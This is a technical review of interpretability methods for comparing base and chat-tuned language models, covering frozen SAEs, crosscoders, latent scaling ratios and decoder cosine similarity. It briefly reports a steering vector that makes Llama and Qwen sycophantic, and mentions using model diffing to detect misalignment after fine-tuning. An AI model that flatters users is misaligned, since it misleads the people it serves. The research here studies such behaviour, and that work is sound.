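Most of these studies don't compare a base model with its chat version. Ning and colleagues start from chat-tuned models, as does Chopra (2026) in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*. Chopra trained separate copies of the chat version of Gemma 3 1B on four tasks, including logical inference, school mathematics and refusing harmful requests. Chopra then compared activations before and after this training using Gemma Scope 2, Google's public collection of SAEs for Gemma 3.

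The cosine between whole activation vectors averaged at least 0.96 in every test. But with the largest SAE, the cosine between the two lists of latent activations fell to 0.56 at layer 22 after training on 2,000 logical-inference examples. After refusal training, the cosine at that layer was 0.98 for whole activation vectors and 0.71 for latent activations.

Chopra takes the gap as evidence that fine-tuning rewrites narrow parts of the model's representations, but some of the gap could come from the measurement. A cosine of 0.96 is an angle of 16 degrees, which puts 28% of the new activation's length at right angles to the old one. Activations in a transformer also often share a large constant part, which keeps their cosine high. But the SAE subtracts a constant before encoding, and small shifts can then push latents across their thresholds, switching them on or off. The latent cosine also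 combines all latents into one number, so it can't show which of them changed.

*SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) examines individual latents, again starting from a chat model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. After fine-tuning on mathematics, the 100 latents that had changed most accounted for 25% of the total change. The model's score on math problems fell quickly when the most-changed latents were zeroed, but it stayed high when random ones were zeroed. This suggests the changes matter for mathematics. However, the most-changed latents are probably also among the most active, so a fairer control would zero equally active latents that had not changed.

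*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) is the closest of these studies to a base–chat comparison. Rofin et al. fine-tuned the pretrained Gemma 3 1B on the preferred replies in Anthropic-HH, a collection of conversations with an assistant, and measured the Euclidean distance between the original and fine-tuned models' latent activations at four layers. At the same training loss, higher learning rates gave larger distances.

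The distance also correlated almost perfectly with the mean principal angle, which measures how far the main directions of the activations have rotated. Some correlation was expected because both grow during training, but the result fits the idea that much of what a frozen SAE detects is rotation.

*What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* describes running a base SAE on Gemma 2 2B's chat version to look for latents that had become more active than in the base model. OpenAI had used this method to detect misalignment after fine-tuning, but the researchers found nothing interpretable. They list several possible reasons, including interference from the chat-format markers, too large a difference between the models, and an SAE with too little capacity or training. They also departed from OpenAI's method by training their SAE partly on chat data and skipping the step of keeping only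 latents with a strong causal effect.

A frozen SAE can also stop working altogether on the fine-tuned model. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, studied the image encoder of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. Their SAE left 22% of the variance unexplained in the original model and 128% after fine-tuning, which is worse than predicting zero. Only 19% of the original latents remained. When they penalized changes in the activations during fine-tuning, the unexplained variance was 23%, and 67% of the latents remained.

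These numbers come from image representations, so they don't apply to chat-tuning. But anyone using a frozen SAE should first check how well it reconstructs the second model's activations. Ning and colleagues found that public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B's chat version explained only about 57% of the variance on their data, and they trained a new SAE on that model.

### Rotation can look like weakening

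Suppose the base model represents a concept as a vector of length 1, and an SAE latent measures the component along that direction with a threshold of 0.7. As in Gemma Scope's SAEs, the threshold sets smaller values to zero and leaves larger ones unchanged, so the latent fires at 1 in the base model. Chat-tuning then rotates the vector, without shortening it, until its cosine with the old direction is 0.6. The component is now 0.6, below the threshold, so the latent stops firing and $\rho_j$ is 0. The chat model still represents the concept at full strength, and later layers that have adapted to the new direction can use it as before.

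A concept that kept its direction but weakened to 0.6 would give the same reading as the rotation, because the encoder reduces the activation to one number, $\mathbf{e}_j \cdot \mathbf{h}$, and both changes lower it equally. Milder rotations also look like weakening, by an amount that depends on the type of SAE. At a cosine of 0.8, this latent fires at 0.8, an apparent loss of 20%. In an SAE with an ordinary ReLU and a bias of −0.7, the activation would fall from 0.3 to 0.1, an apparent loss of two thirds.

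Larger activations can have the opposite effect. An input with a reading of 0.65 doesn't activate the latent. If the whole chat activation is 10% longer, the reading is 0.715 and the latent fires, so a uniform increase in size looks like the latent firing in more contexts. Pre-activations avoid these jumps (in the first example, the value would fall from 1 to 0.6 instead of 0), but they can't distinguish rotation from weakening either.

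### Latent scaling

Minder and colleagues developed latent scaling to test whether chat-only latents are really absent from the base model. They take a latent's activation $f_j$ and its chat decoder vector from the crosscoder, and find the multiple $\beta$ of their product that best fits the activations of model $m$:

$$\beta_j^m = \underset{\beta}{\operatorname{argmin}} \sum_i \left\|\beta f_j(x_i)\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}} - \mathbf{h}^m(x_i)\right\|^2$$

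Multiplying out the square gives

$$\beta^2\,\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\|^2 \sum_i f_j(x_i)^2 - 2\beta \sum_i f_j(x_i)\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}} \cdot \mathbf{h}^m(x_i) + \sum_i \|\mathbf{h}^m(x_i)\|^2$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\beta$ to zero then gives

$$\beta_j^m = \frac{\sum_i f_j(x_i)\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}} \cdot \mathbf{h}^m(x_i)}{\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\|^2 \sum_i f_j(x_i)^2}$$

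The dot product measures how much of the activation lies along the latent's chat direction. Inputs that activate the latent strongly count for more, and inputs on which it is silent don't count at all. The latent scaling ratio compares the two models, and the denominators cancel:

$$\nu_j = \frac{\beta_j^{\text{base}}}{\beta_j^{\text{chat}}} = \frac{\sum_i f_j(x_i)\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}} \cdot \mathbf{h}^{\text{base}}(x_i)}{\sum_i f_j(x_i)\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}} \cdot \mathbf{h}^{\text{chat}}(x_i)}$$

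For example, suppose a latent has a chat decoder vector of length 1 and fires on two inputs, with activations of 10 and 5. If the dot products are 10 and 5 in the chat model, $\beta^{\text{chat}}$ is $(100 + 25)/125 = 1$. If they are 6 and 2 in the base model, $\beta^{\text{base}}$ is $(60 + 10)/125 = 0.56$, so $\nu$ is 0.56.

A value of $\nu$ near 0 indicates a latent specific to the chat model, and a value near 1 indicates one equally present in both models. Minder and colleagues use a ratio because concepts overlap in activation space, which can make $\beta^{\text{base}}$ positive even for a concept the base model lacks. The ratio only partly corrects for this. If overlapping concepts add 0.5 to $\beta$ in both models, and the latent's own concept adds 1 in the chat model alone, $\nu$ is $0.5/1.5 = 0.33$ instead of 0.

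Two variants replace $\mathbf{h}^m$ with a narrower target. The error version, $\nu^\varepsilon$, uses the activation minus everything the crosscoder reconstructs with its other latents, which removes much of the overlap. The reconstruction version, $\nu^r$, uses the crosscoder's reconstruction $\widetilde{\mathbf{h}}^m$.

Comparing $\nu^\varepsilon$ and $\nu^r$ helps explain why a supposedly chat-only latent fits the base model. Suppose the chat activations contain 10 units of a concept and the base activations contain 4, but the latent's base decoder vector is zero. If the base reconstruction leaves out those 4 units, $\nu^\varepsilon$ is 0.4 and $\nu^r$ is 0, which points to complete shrinkage. If other latents reconstruct them, a fault called latent decoupling, $\nu^\varepsilon$ is 0 and $\nu^r$ is 0.4.

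### What the ratio measures for an isolated latent

The meaning of $\nu$ is clearest for an isolated latent, one whose directions nothing else in the activations overlaps. The other concepts then drop out of the dot products, and we can treat the activations as $f_j(x)\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}$ and $f_j(x)\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}$. Substituting these gives $\beta_j^{\text{chat}} = 1$ and

$$\nu_j = \beta_j^{\text{base}} = \frac{\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}} \cdot \mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}}{\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\|^2} = \cos\theta_j \, \frac{\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\|} = \frac{\cos\theta_j}{r_j}$$

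So $\nu$ combines the decoder cosine similarity with the inverse of the norm ratio, and different changes can produce the same value:

| Change in the chat model | Norm ratio $r$ | Angle | $\nu$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0° | 1 |
| Doubled in strength | 2 | 0° | 0.5 |
| Rotated | 1 | 60° | 0.5 |
| Halved in strength | 0.5 | 0° | 2 |
| Halved and rotated | 0.5 | 60° | 1 |

The last row is the most misleading, because a latent that has lost half its strength and turned by 60 degrees gets the same score as an unchanged one. Latent scaling at least avoids the jumps that a threshold causes. For the concept that rotated to a cosine of 0.6, $\nu$ is 0.6, while the frozen SAE's ratio is 0.

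A change in firing context also affects $\nu$. Minder and colleagues illustrate this with a toy case in which the latent is either on or off, and the target contains the concept either with strength $\alpha$ or not at all. The coefficient is then

$$\beta = \alpha \cdot P(\text{concept present in target} \mid \text{latent active})$$

If the base model has the concept at full strength and in the same direction, but on only half of the inputs where the latent fires, $\nu$ is 0.5, the same as for a doubling in strength or a 60-degree rotation. In this simplified setting the three effects multiply, so modest changes can together roughly halve $\nu$. A base model with 80% of the chat model's strength, a cosine of 0.8, and the concept on 80% of the firing inputs would give a $\nu$ of 0.51.

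### Checking the chat-only class

For Gemma 2 2B, Minder and colleagues calculated the ratios on 50 million tokens. The failure rates of the chat-only classes depend on one cutoff, a $\nu$ above 0.6:

| Base and chat pair | Crosscoder | Chat-only latents | False by $\nu > 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | L1 | 3,176 | 2,132 (67.1%) |
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 134 | 1 (0.7%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | L1 | 2,442 | 1,210 (49.5%) |
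| Llama 3.1 8B | BatchTopK | 97 | 13 (13.4%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | L1 | 1,844 | 1,071 (58.1%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | BatchTopK | 17 | 2 (11.8%) |

A chat-only latent's chat decoder vector is at least five times as long as its base vector, so $\nu$ should be at most 0.2 if the latent is isolated. A value above 0.6 means the base activations contain at least three times as much of the chat direction as the decoder vectors imply. The BatchTopK figure for Llama 3.2 1B is based on only 17 latents.

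A latent that passes this test isn't necessarily new in the chat model, because the cutoff of 0.6 would accept a concept whose strength chat-tuning had merely doubled. Minder and colleagues use stricter cutoffs in their main analysis, calling a latent chat-specific only if $\nu^r$ is below 0.5 and $\nu^\varepsilon$ is below 0.2. They also compare chat-only latents with shared ones. In the public crosscoder from Kissane and colleagues, which has an L1 penalty, 17.7% of the chat-only latents fell within the range covering the middle 95% of shared latents, but only 1.1% fell within the middle half. So even in an L1 crosscoder, most chat-only latents differ somewhat from typical shared ones.

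Latent scaling also finds candidates that the decoder norms miss. In Gemma's BatchTopK crosscoder, 301 latents had ratios below 0.2, compared with 13 in the L1 crosscoder. Only 134 BatchTopK latents count as chat-only, so at least 167 of the 301 do not. Each of these has a base vector more than a fifth as long as its chat vector, so an isolated latent that differed only in strength would have a $\nu$ above 0.2. Many of them have probably rotated or occur on fewer inputs in the base model, unless their decoder vectors are inaccurate.

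Minder and colleagues report that $\nu$ correlates strongly with how much more each fitted latent reduces the squared error in one model than in the other. This is weak support for the method, because the reduction from a least-squares fit is proportional to $\beta^2$, so the correlation follows almost directly from the algebra. Their patching tests are better evidence. They used $\nu^\varepsilon$ and $\nu^r$ to rank the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents by how chat-specific they were, then added either the top or the bottom half to base activations. Adding the top half brought the output closer to the chat model's than adding the bottom half did.

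### Using the ratio on shared latents

Minder and colleagues designed $\nu$ for chat-only latents and tested it on them. Using it to measure how much a shared latent has changed extends their method and requires adjusting some of their rules.

For a shared latent, a high $\nu^r$ no longer indicates a fault, since the latent's own base vector contributes to the base reconstruction. The error version is more useful because it leaves out the other latents. Minder and colleagues discard latents with a negative $\beta^{\text{base}}$, which they think are artifacts. For a shared latent, a negative value could mean the base direction points partly the opposite way, so it is worth examining.

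Shared latents by definition have norm ratios between 0.8 and 1.25. For an isolated latent, changes in strength within that range can only move $\nu$ within the same range. A shared latent with a $\nu$ of 0.5 must therefore have changed in some other way, or have decoder vectors that fit the activations poorly.

Latent scaling also works without a crosscoder. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* applies it to an SAE trained only on the chat model, where $\nu$ measures how much of a pattern the base model has on the inputs where the chat model has it. The researchers found many more chat-specific latents this way than with the crosscoder, but they warn that the approach makes it hard to detect latents the base model already had that the chat model uses in new contexts. Because $\nu$ averages over all the contexts where such a latent fires, the old contexts can keep it high.

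An SAE was also trained on the difference between the two models' activations. A concept that is identical in both models cancels out in this difference, while one that has doubled in strength leaves a difference as large as its original strength. The doubled concept's $\nu$ would again be 0.5, so the score still can't distinguish an amplified concept from a partly new one.

For an isolated latent, a second fit would separate rotation from a change in strength. This fit repeats the calculation with the base decoder vector and divides the chat model's coefficient by the base model's, which gives $\nu'_j = r_j \cos\theta_j$. Then $\nu_j\nu'_j = \cos^2\theta_j$ and $\nu'_j/\nu_j = r_j^2$. A latent that has doubled in strength gives $\nu_j = 0.5$ and $\nu'_j = 2$, while one that has rotated by 60 degrees gives 0.5 for both. But a concept that the base model has at full strength on only half of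 the firing inputs also gives 0.5 and 2. Distinguishing this case from a doubling requires knowing on which inputs the base model has the concept, which can't be recovered from an average over all the firing inputs.

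## Comparing decoder directions by cosine similarity

The decoder cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle $\theta_j$ between a latent's base and chat decoder vectors. It measures only direction, whereas latent scaling mixes direction with strength and the contexts in which the latent fires. It doesn't depend on the vectors' lengths, so unlike the norm ratio, it needs no correction for larger chat activations.

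In the simplest case, the L1 penalty doesn't distort the cosine either. Take a latent that fires at a constant level of 1, and let $\mathbf{y}$ be the vector it should write for one model. The decoder vector that minimizes $\|\mathbf{y} - \mathbf{d}\|^2 + \lambda\|\mathbf{d}\|$ is

$$\mathbf{d} = \left(1 - \frac{\lambda}{2\|\mathbf{y}\|}\right)\mathbf{y}$$

as long as the factor in brackets is positive. The penalty shortens the vector without turning it.

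### The scale of the cosine

In a space with $d$ dimensions, the cosine between two random directions averages 0 and has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$. Gemma 2 2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so the standard deviation is 1/48, or about 0.02. A cosine of 0.3 is about 14 standard deviations above that average, so a latent at that level has probably kept part of its original direction. But decoder vectors aren't spread evenly through the space, so unrelated latents may have higher cosines than random vectors do. Comparing each latent's base vector with other latents' chat vectors would give a more realistic baseline.

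Near 1, the cosine barely responds to small angles, because $1 - \cos\theta$ grows roughly with the square of the angle. Values that look close to 1 can hide large turns. In this table, both decoder vectors have length 1:

| Cosine | Angle | Length of the difference vector | Part of the chat vector at right angles to the base vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 8° | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 0.95 | 18° | 0.32 | 0.31 |
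| 0.9 | 26° | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| 0.7 | 46° | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 60° | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 0 | 90° | 1.41 | 1.00 |

When the lengths differ too, the squared difference splits into a part from strength and a part from direction:

$$\frac{\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}} - \mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\|^2}{\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\|^2} = (r_j - 1)^2 + 2r_j(1 - \cos\theta_j)$$

The shared class that Minder and colleagues use includes latents with a norm ratio of up to 1.25. At that ratio, the difference in norm contributes 0.06 to this sum, and a cosine of 0.9 contributes another 0.25, four times as much. Calling latents "aligned" when their cosine is above 0.9 therefore allows larger changes in direction than the shared class allows in norm.

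### The published distributions

In the original test on Claude 3 Sonnet, Lindsey and colleagues found that the two decoder vectors were highly aligned for almost all shared latents. For a few thousand, the correlation was very low or negative. These latents make up well under 1% of the shared latents, but there are roughly as many of them as there are latents exclusive to either model, so they could represent a comparable amount of change.

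*Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* repeated the check on Gemma 2 2B in October 2024, for latents with relative norms between 0.3 and 0.7. It also found that the vast majority of these latents have highly aligned decoder directions, while some have very low or negative cosine similarity. It doesn't report a percentage or define a cutoff for "highly aligned". The code released with it, *crosscoder model diff replication*, confirms that these relative norms are the norm share $R$. The code plots the number of latents on a logarithmic scale, which keeps the few exceptions visible beside thousands of aligned latents.

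Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared a base model with a "helpful-only" version, fine-tuned to follow requests but not to refuse harmful ones. Both were smaller models similar to Claude 3 Sonnet. The cosines of the shared latents peaked near 1 but were broadly distributed, with some below zero. The low-cosine latents often fired in specific contexts and tended to respond to one particular token. In contrast, latents exclusive to one model fired about ten times as often as shared latents and often seemed to respond to unrelated things. Low-cosine shared latents may therefore be easier to start with when inspecting changes by hand.

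Latents that fire on a single token may tend to have low cosines because their decoder vectors also capture whatever else each model represents at that token. Suppose a latent fires only on the word "Sure". At that word, the chat model may represent that a helpful answer will follow, while the base model represents several kinds of continuation. These differences can end up in the two decoder vectors. A latent that fires on many different words averages most of them out. If so, a single-token latent can have a low cosine even though both models represent the token in the same direction. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues report the pattern but don't test what causes it.

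### Two results for the same pair of models

Minder and colleagues found that 90% of the shared latents in their L1 crosscoder have a cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with only 61% in their BatchTopK crosscoder. They describe both results as strong alignment. Both crosscoders were trained on the same text and the same layer of the same two models, with approximately the same sparsity, so the 29-point gap must come from the crosscoders rather than from chat-tuning.

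If the percentages apply to the full published counts of shared latents, they correspond to these approximate numbers:

| | L1 crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| Shared latents | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Cosine above 0.9 | 48,200 | 38,000 |
| Cosine of 0.9 or below | 5,400 | 24,300 |

The BatchTopK crosscoder has about 8,800 more shared latents than the L1 crosscoder but about 10,000 fewer well-aligned ones. Adding low-cosine latents to the shared class would not explain this drop, because it would leave the number of well-aligned latents unchanged.

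One cause follows from the loss functions. Minder and colleagues show that the L1 loss is the same whether a crosscoder represents a concept with one shared latent or with a base-only latent and a chat-only latent that fire together. The penalty for the shared latent is

$$f_j\left(\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\|\right) = f_j\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\| + f_j\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\|$$

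and the right-hand side is the penalty for the pair. This holds for any angle between the vectors. BatchTopK, however, counts active latents, so the pair uses two places in the budget instead of one. A concept that chat-tuning has rotated should therefore remain a single low-cosine latent under BatchTopK, while under L1 it may split in two and disappear from the shared class.

The effect is too small to explain the gap. Each split needs a base-only latent, and the L1 crosscoder has only 1,437 of them. Even if all of them came from rotated concepts, they would account for less than 8% of the roughly 18,900 extra low-cosine latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder.

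Other explanations are possible, but they are hypotheses:

- BatchTopK also saves a place in the budget when one latent combines two *different* patterns, one from each model, which lowers the cosine without any rotation. The L1 penalty offers no such saving, and the L1 crosscoder, which leaves more variance unexplained in both models, may not represent some of these patterns at all.
- The decoder vectors started training at a length of 0.05 in the L1 crosscoder and 1.0 in the BatchTopK crosscoder. Minder and colleagues call this setting crucial for convergence. Since the base and chat vectors start out identical, a longer starting vector should, if anything, keep the cosines higher, which is the opposite of what happened. But the starting length may also affect which patterns a latent learns.
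- The percentages come from one crosscoder of each type, so some of the gap could be ordinary variation between training runs. With tens of thousands of latents in each crosscoder, this probably isn't the main cause.

To separate these, one could retrain both types with the same starting length and several random seeds, changing one setting at a time.

Until then, the share of aligned latents can't be treated as a measure of how many concepts kept their direction during chat-tuning. About one shared latent in ten appears to have turned by more than 26 degrees in the L1 crosscoder, and nearly four in ten in the BatchTopK crosscoder. The cosine is safer for ranking latents within one crosscoder. If a latent has a low cosine, it makes sense to look for its counterpart in a second crosscoder, by matching base decoder vectors and the inputs that activate the latents, and check whether the cosine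 is low there too.

### Known rotations in a toy model

Nobody knows how far each concept's direction has rotated between a real base model and its chat version. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues therefore generated synthetic activations for two artificial models, using concept directions they chose. Some concepts belonged to both models and others to only one, and the researchers controlled how often each occurred and how strong it was. A crosscoder trained on this data gave a spread of cosines for the shared latents, as in real models. Rotating the shared concepts further between the two models shifted the distribution toward lower cosines. The researchers take this as support for interpreting low-cosine latents as the same concepts, used differently.

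The experiment shows that real rotation lowers the cosines, but combining different patterns in one latent would also lower them, so a low cosine isn't enough to infer rotation. The published result is a shift in the whole distribution of cosines, so we don't know how closely an individual latent's cosine followed the rotation of its concept.

For a latent that covers exactly one concept and overlaps with nothing else, the two angles are equal. This breaks down when the dictionary is too small. Suppose one latent covers two concepts, $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$, which occur equally often but never together. Chat-tuning leaves $\mathbf{a}$ alone and turns $\mathbf{b}$ by 90 degrees to $\mathbf{b}'$. If all three vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, the decoder vectors are

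$$\mathbf{d}^{\text{base}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{b}), \qquad \mathbf{d}^{\text{chat}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{b}'), \qquad \cos\theta = \frac{1/4}{1/2} = 0.5$$

The crosscoder then shows a 60-degree rotation, although one concept didn't turn at all and the other turned by 90 degrees. In some of the toy experiments, the dictionary had 1,024 latents for 700 concepts, which Mishra-Sharma and colleagues consider closer to real conditions than having many spare latents. Latents that mix concepts in this way should therefore be common in real crosscoders.

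The phrase "used differently" also overstates the experiment's result, because how a model uses a concept depends on its later layers, and the toy model has none.

Lindsey and colleagues found that a latent's decoder direction can change even within a single model. They trained a crosscoder on the residual stream before an MLP, the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately, and on the output of that MLP. For latents with similar decoder lengths on both sides, they compared the two directions. The directions agreed only weakly on average, and the agreement varied a lot from latent to latent. They interpret this to mean that MLPs relay many concepts without transforming them but write them along a different axis. If so, a low cosine between base and chat need not mean that the concept itself has changed.

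### From a high cosine to "same concept, same function"

Lindsey and colleagues conclude from the high alignment that shared latents "represent the same concept, and perform the same function" in the two models. Kissane and colleagues repeat this conclusion for Gemma. But cosine similarity alone doesn't establish that either the concept or the function is the same.

The claim about concepts requires, among other things, that the pattern occurs on the same inputs in both models. Neither the crosscoder's single activation nor the cosine can show this. If the base model has the pattern on only half of the inputs where the latent fires, the base decoder vector gets shorter but the cosine is still 1. If the base model also has the pattern on many other inputs, the norms and the cosine may not change, as long as other latents cover those inputs. Minder and colleagues also found twin latents, one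 in each model, that point in almost the same direction but fire mostly on different inputs. Each of these latents is specific to one model, but they show that latents with similar directions can fire in different contexts.

A high cosine between a latent's base and chat decoder vectors is better evidence that the activations changed little on the inputs where the latent fires than that the latent stands for one stable concept. Both vectors are averages over those same inputs. If the base and chat activations are similar, which is usual after light fine-tuning, their averages will be similar for almost any choice of inputs. Even a latent that fires on an arbitrary set of tokens would therefore tend to have a high cosine.

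A latent's function can change even when the cosine is 1, because the later layers may have changed. A modest change in direction can also have a large effect. If both vectors have unit length and their cosine is 0.9, the chat vector has a component of 0.44 in a direction where the base vector had none. A neuron that reads the base vector's direction receives 0.9 instead of 1, while one that reads the new direction receives 0.44 instead of 0. If the second neuron's weights are large, this new component could affect the output more than the rest of the vector does.

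A better test compares a latent's effects in the two models. The parenthesis latent passes a simple version of this test, because it promotes a closing parenthesis in both. This supports the claim that it has the same function in both models, which its cosine similarity couldn't do. A study could run the test on a random sample of shared latents at different cosine levels, and check whether latents above 0.9 have more similar effects than latents at 0.5.

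### Starting points and random seeds

In the crosscoders from Minder and colleagues, each latent's two decoder vectors start out identical, which could inflate the cosines. If training doesn't fully erase the starting vector, both decoder vectors keep part of it, and this makes them more similar for a reason unrelated to the models. This is a hypothesis, and the effect may not be significant.

Some evidence suggests that identical starting points aren't the main reason for high cosines. According to *crosscoder model diff replication*, Kissane and colleagues drew the base and chat decoder vectors independently at random, so the cosines started within a few hundredths of zero. Most shared latents still ended up highly aligned, so training must have aligned them. The two studies also differ in dictionary size, training text and activation scaling, so this isn't a controlled comparison. We also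 can't tell whether identical starting points raise the cosines slightly, because Kissane and colleagues give no percentage to compare.

The two kinds of starting point should bias the cosine in opposite directions. Suppose training has learned two vectors of length 1 with a true cosine of 0.6, and each still carries a leftover of length 0.5 at right angles to everything else. With identical starting points the leftovers are the same, and with independent ones they are unrelated to each other:

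$$\cos\theta_{\text{identical}} = \frac{0.6 + 0.25}{1.25} = 0.68, \qquad \cos\theta_{\text{independent}} = \frac{0.6}{1.25} = 0.48$$

Training one crosscoder of each kind on the same data would therefore give an upper and a lower estimate. If the two agree, the starting point doesn't matter. Any remaining effect of the starting point should be largest in latents that rarely fire, because a decoder vector gets a training signal only when its latent is active. Plotting the cosine against firing frequency would be an easy first check.

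An even simpler control is to train a crosscoder on the base model and an exact copy of it, initializing the two decoders independently. The two models' activations are identical, so for any latent that activates, the two best-fitting decoder vectors are identical too. Any cosine below 1 therefore comes from incomplete training, and a base–chat cosine would have to be clearly lower than these to count as a change.

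Repeated training with different random seeds tests whether the same latents appear at all. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained their dedicated feature crosscoder on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B with three seeds. A broad Qwen latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions appeared in all three runs. Llama's latent for American exceptionalism appeared in two, as did more specific Qwen latents for Chinese political narratives. These latents are exclusive to one model, and the two models are unrelated, so the result doesn't carry over to the cosines of shared latents. But it suggests that the list of latents from a single run may be incomplete.

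For shared latents, a seed test would match latents across runs and compare their base–chat cosines. If a latent scores 0.5 in one run and 0.95 in the next, the low value reflects how that crosscoder divided up the activations. The cosine between the two runs' *base* vectors also shows whether the matched latents are the same latent.

### Rotations of the whole space and models of different width

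Chat-tuning could also rotate all directions together. If every vector in the residual stream rotated in the same way and the later layers' weights changed to match, the model would behave exactly as before, but the cosines would fall. A large rotation is unlikely because most shared latents keep high cosines in every study so far. A smaller one is harder to rule out. If every direction rotated by 15 degrees, no unchanged latent could have a cosine above 0.97. A common rotation can't explain the gap between the L1 and BatchTopK results, because it would affect both crosscoders equally.

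The effect is easy to remove. One finds the rotation $\mathbf{Q}$ that best maps the base decoder vectors of the shared latents onto their chat vectors,

$$\mathbf{Q} = \underset{\mathbf{Q}^\top\mathbf{Q} = \mathbf{I}}{\operatorname{argmin}} \sum_j \left\|\mathbf{Q}\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}} - \mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\right\|^2$$

and then calculates the cosine between $\mathbf{Q}\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}$ and $\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}$. (The constraint also allows reflections, which shouldn't matter for two closely related models.) Fitting $\mathbf{Q}$ on one half of the latents and measuring cosines on the other half prevents it from fitting the very changes it should reveal. Latents whose cosine stays low after the correction have moved relative to the others.

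The plain cosine is uninformative for unrelated models. Jiralerspong and Bricken simulated this case by applying a random affine map, a linear transformation plus a shift, to the concept vectors of one of their two artificial models. The models share these concepts by construction, but the concepts' directions in the two models would match only by chance. If the models' activations have different numbers of dimensions, the cosine is undefined because there is no dot product between them. The norm share still works because it uses only lengths.

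Shared latents can have matching effects in unrelated models. Jiralerspong and Bricken took a vector that makes Llama sycophantic, which they had found without using the crosscoder. They selected the shared latents whose Llama decoder vectors had the highest cosine similarity to it, then averaged those latents' Qwen decoder vectors, weighted by cosine similarity. Adding this average to Qwen's activations made Qwen sycophantic in a very similar way. This shows that pairs of decoder vectors can correspond in function without a shared coordinate system, though it doesn't establish the function of any single latent, because the average combines several.

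One could compare directions between such models by first translating them with a linear map like the one Jiralerspong and Bricken used to check their exclusive latents. One could then compute the cosine between a translated decoder vector and its partner, even when the widths differ. But unlike a pure rotation, a general linear map can stretch some directions and shrink others. A low cosine after translation could mean that the latent has no close equivalent in the other model, or only that the map is inaccurate in that part of the space.

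## Detecting changes in when a latent fires

A crosscoder has only one activation per latent, so the inputs on which a shared latent fires aren't enough to determine whether the concept is present in the base model, the chat model or both. This is why Minder and colleagues can't tell new latents from old ones whose activation patterns have shifted, a problem they leave to future work. A frozen SAE can't answer this alone either, because rotation also affects when its latents fire.

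In a crosscoder, a change in firing context tends to appear as extra latents. An example from Minder and colleagues shows how.

### One concept on partly different inputs

Suppose both models represent a concept $C$ along the same direction $\mathbf{d}_C$, but on inputs that only partly overlap. Its activation in each model is then a sum of two parts:

$$f_C^{\text{chat}}(x) = f^{\text{both}}(x) + f^{\text{chat-excl}}(x), \qquad f_C^{\text{base}}(x) = f^{\text{both}}(x) + f^{\text{base-excl}}(x)$$

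For the parenthesis concept, this could mean that both models have it after acronyms in prose, only the chat model has it in code, and only the base model has it in tables. The ideal dictionary would use three latents, all with direction $\mathbf{d}_C$:

- a shared latent that fires on prose and writes to both models
- a chat-only latent that fires on code
- a base-only latent that fires on tables

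But two latents can produce the same reconstructions. A chat-only latent fires on prose and code, and a base-only latent fires on prose and tables. If $\mathbf{d}_C$ has length 1 and the concept always has strength 1, the costs per input are:

| Input | L1 penalty, three latents | L1 penalty, two latents | Active latents, three-latent version | Active latents, two-latent version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
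| Prose (both models) | 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Code (chat model) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tables (base model) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The L1 penalties are equal on every row, so the loss doesn't favor the three-latent version. The two-latent version also leaves a dictionary entry free for something else. It is an example of latent decoupling, because its chat-only latent is truly specific to the chat model on code, but on prose the base model has the concept too, and the base-only latent reconstructs it.

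Someone who examines only shared latents will miss the change in either version. In the three-latent version, the shared latent has equal decoder norms and a cosine of 1, as it would if the concept hadn't changed. The two-latent version has no shared latent.

The encoder makes the three-latent version harder to learn than the table suggests. The shared latent has to fire when both models have the concept but not when only one does, and it can only compare a weighted sum of the two activations with a threshold. This works if the concept always has strength 1, because the sum is 2 for both models and 1 for a single model. But if the strength varies between 1 and 3, a strong concept in one model gives 3, while a weak concept in both gives only 2. Once strengths vary more than twofold, no weights and threshold can separate these cases unless something else in the activations identifies the context.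 The two-latent version doesn't have this problem, because each latent needs only one model's activations.

BatchTopK limits how many latents can be active, and the three-latent version uses one fewer on every prose input. Minder and colleagues therefore expect training to favor it, although it takes up more of the dictionary.

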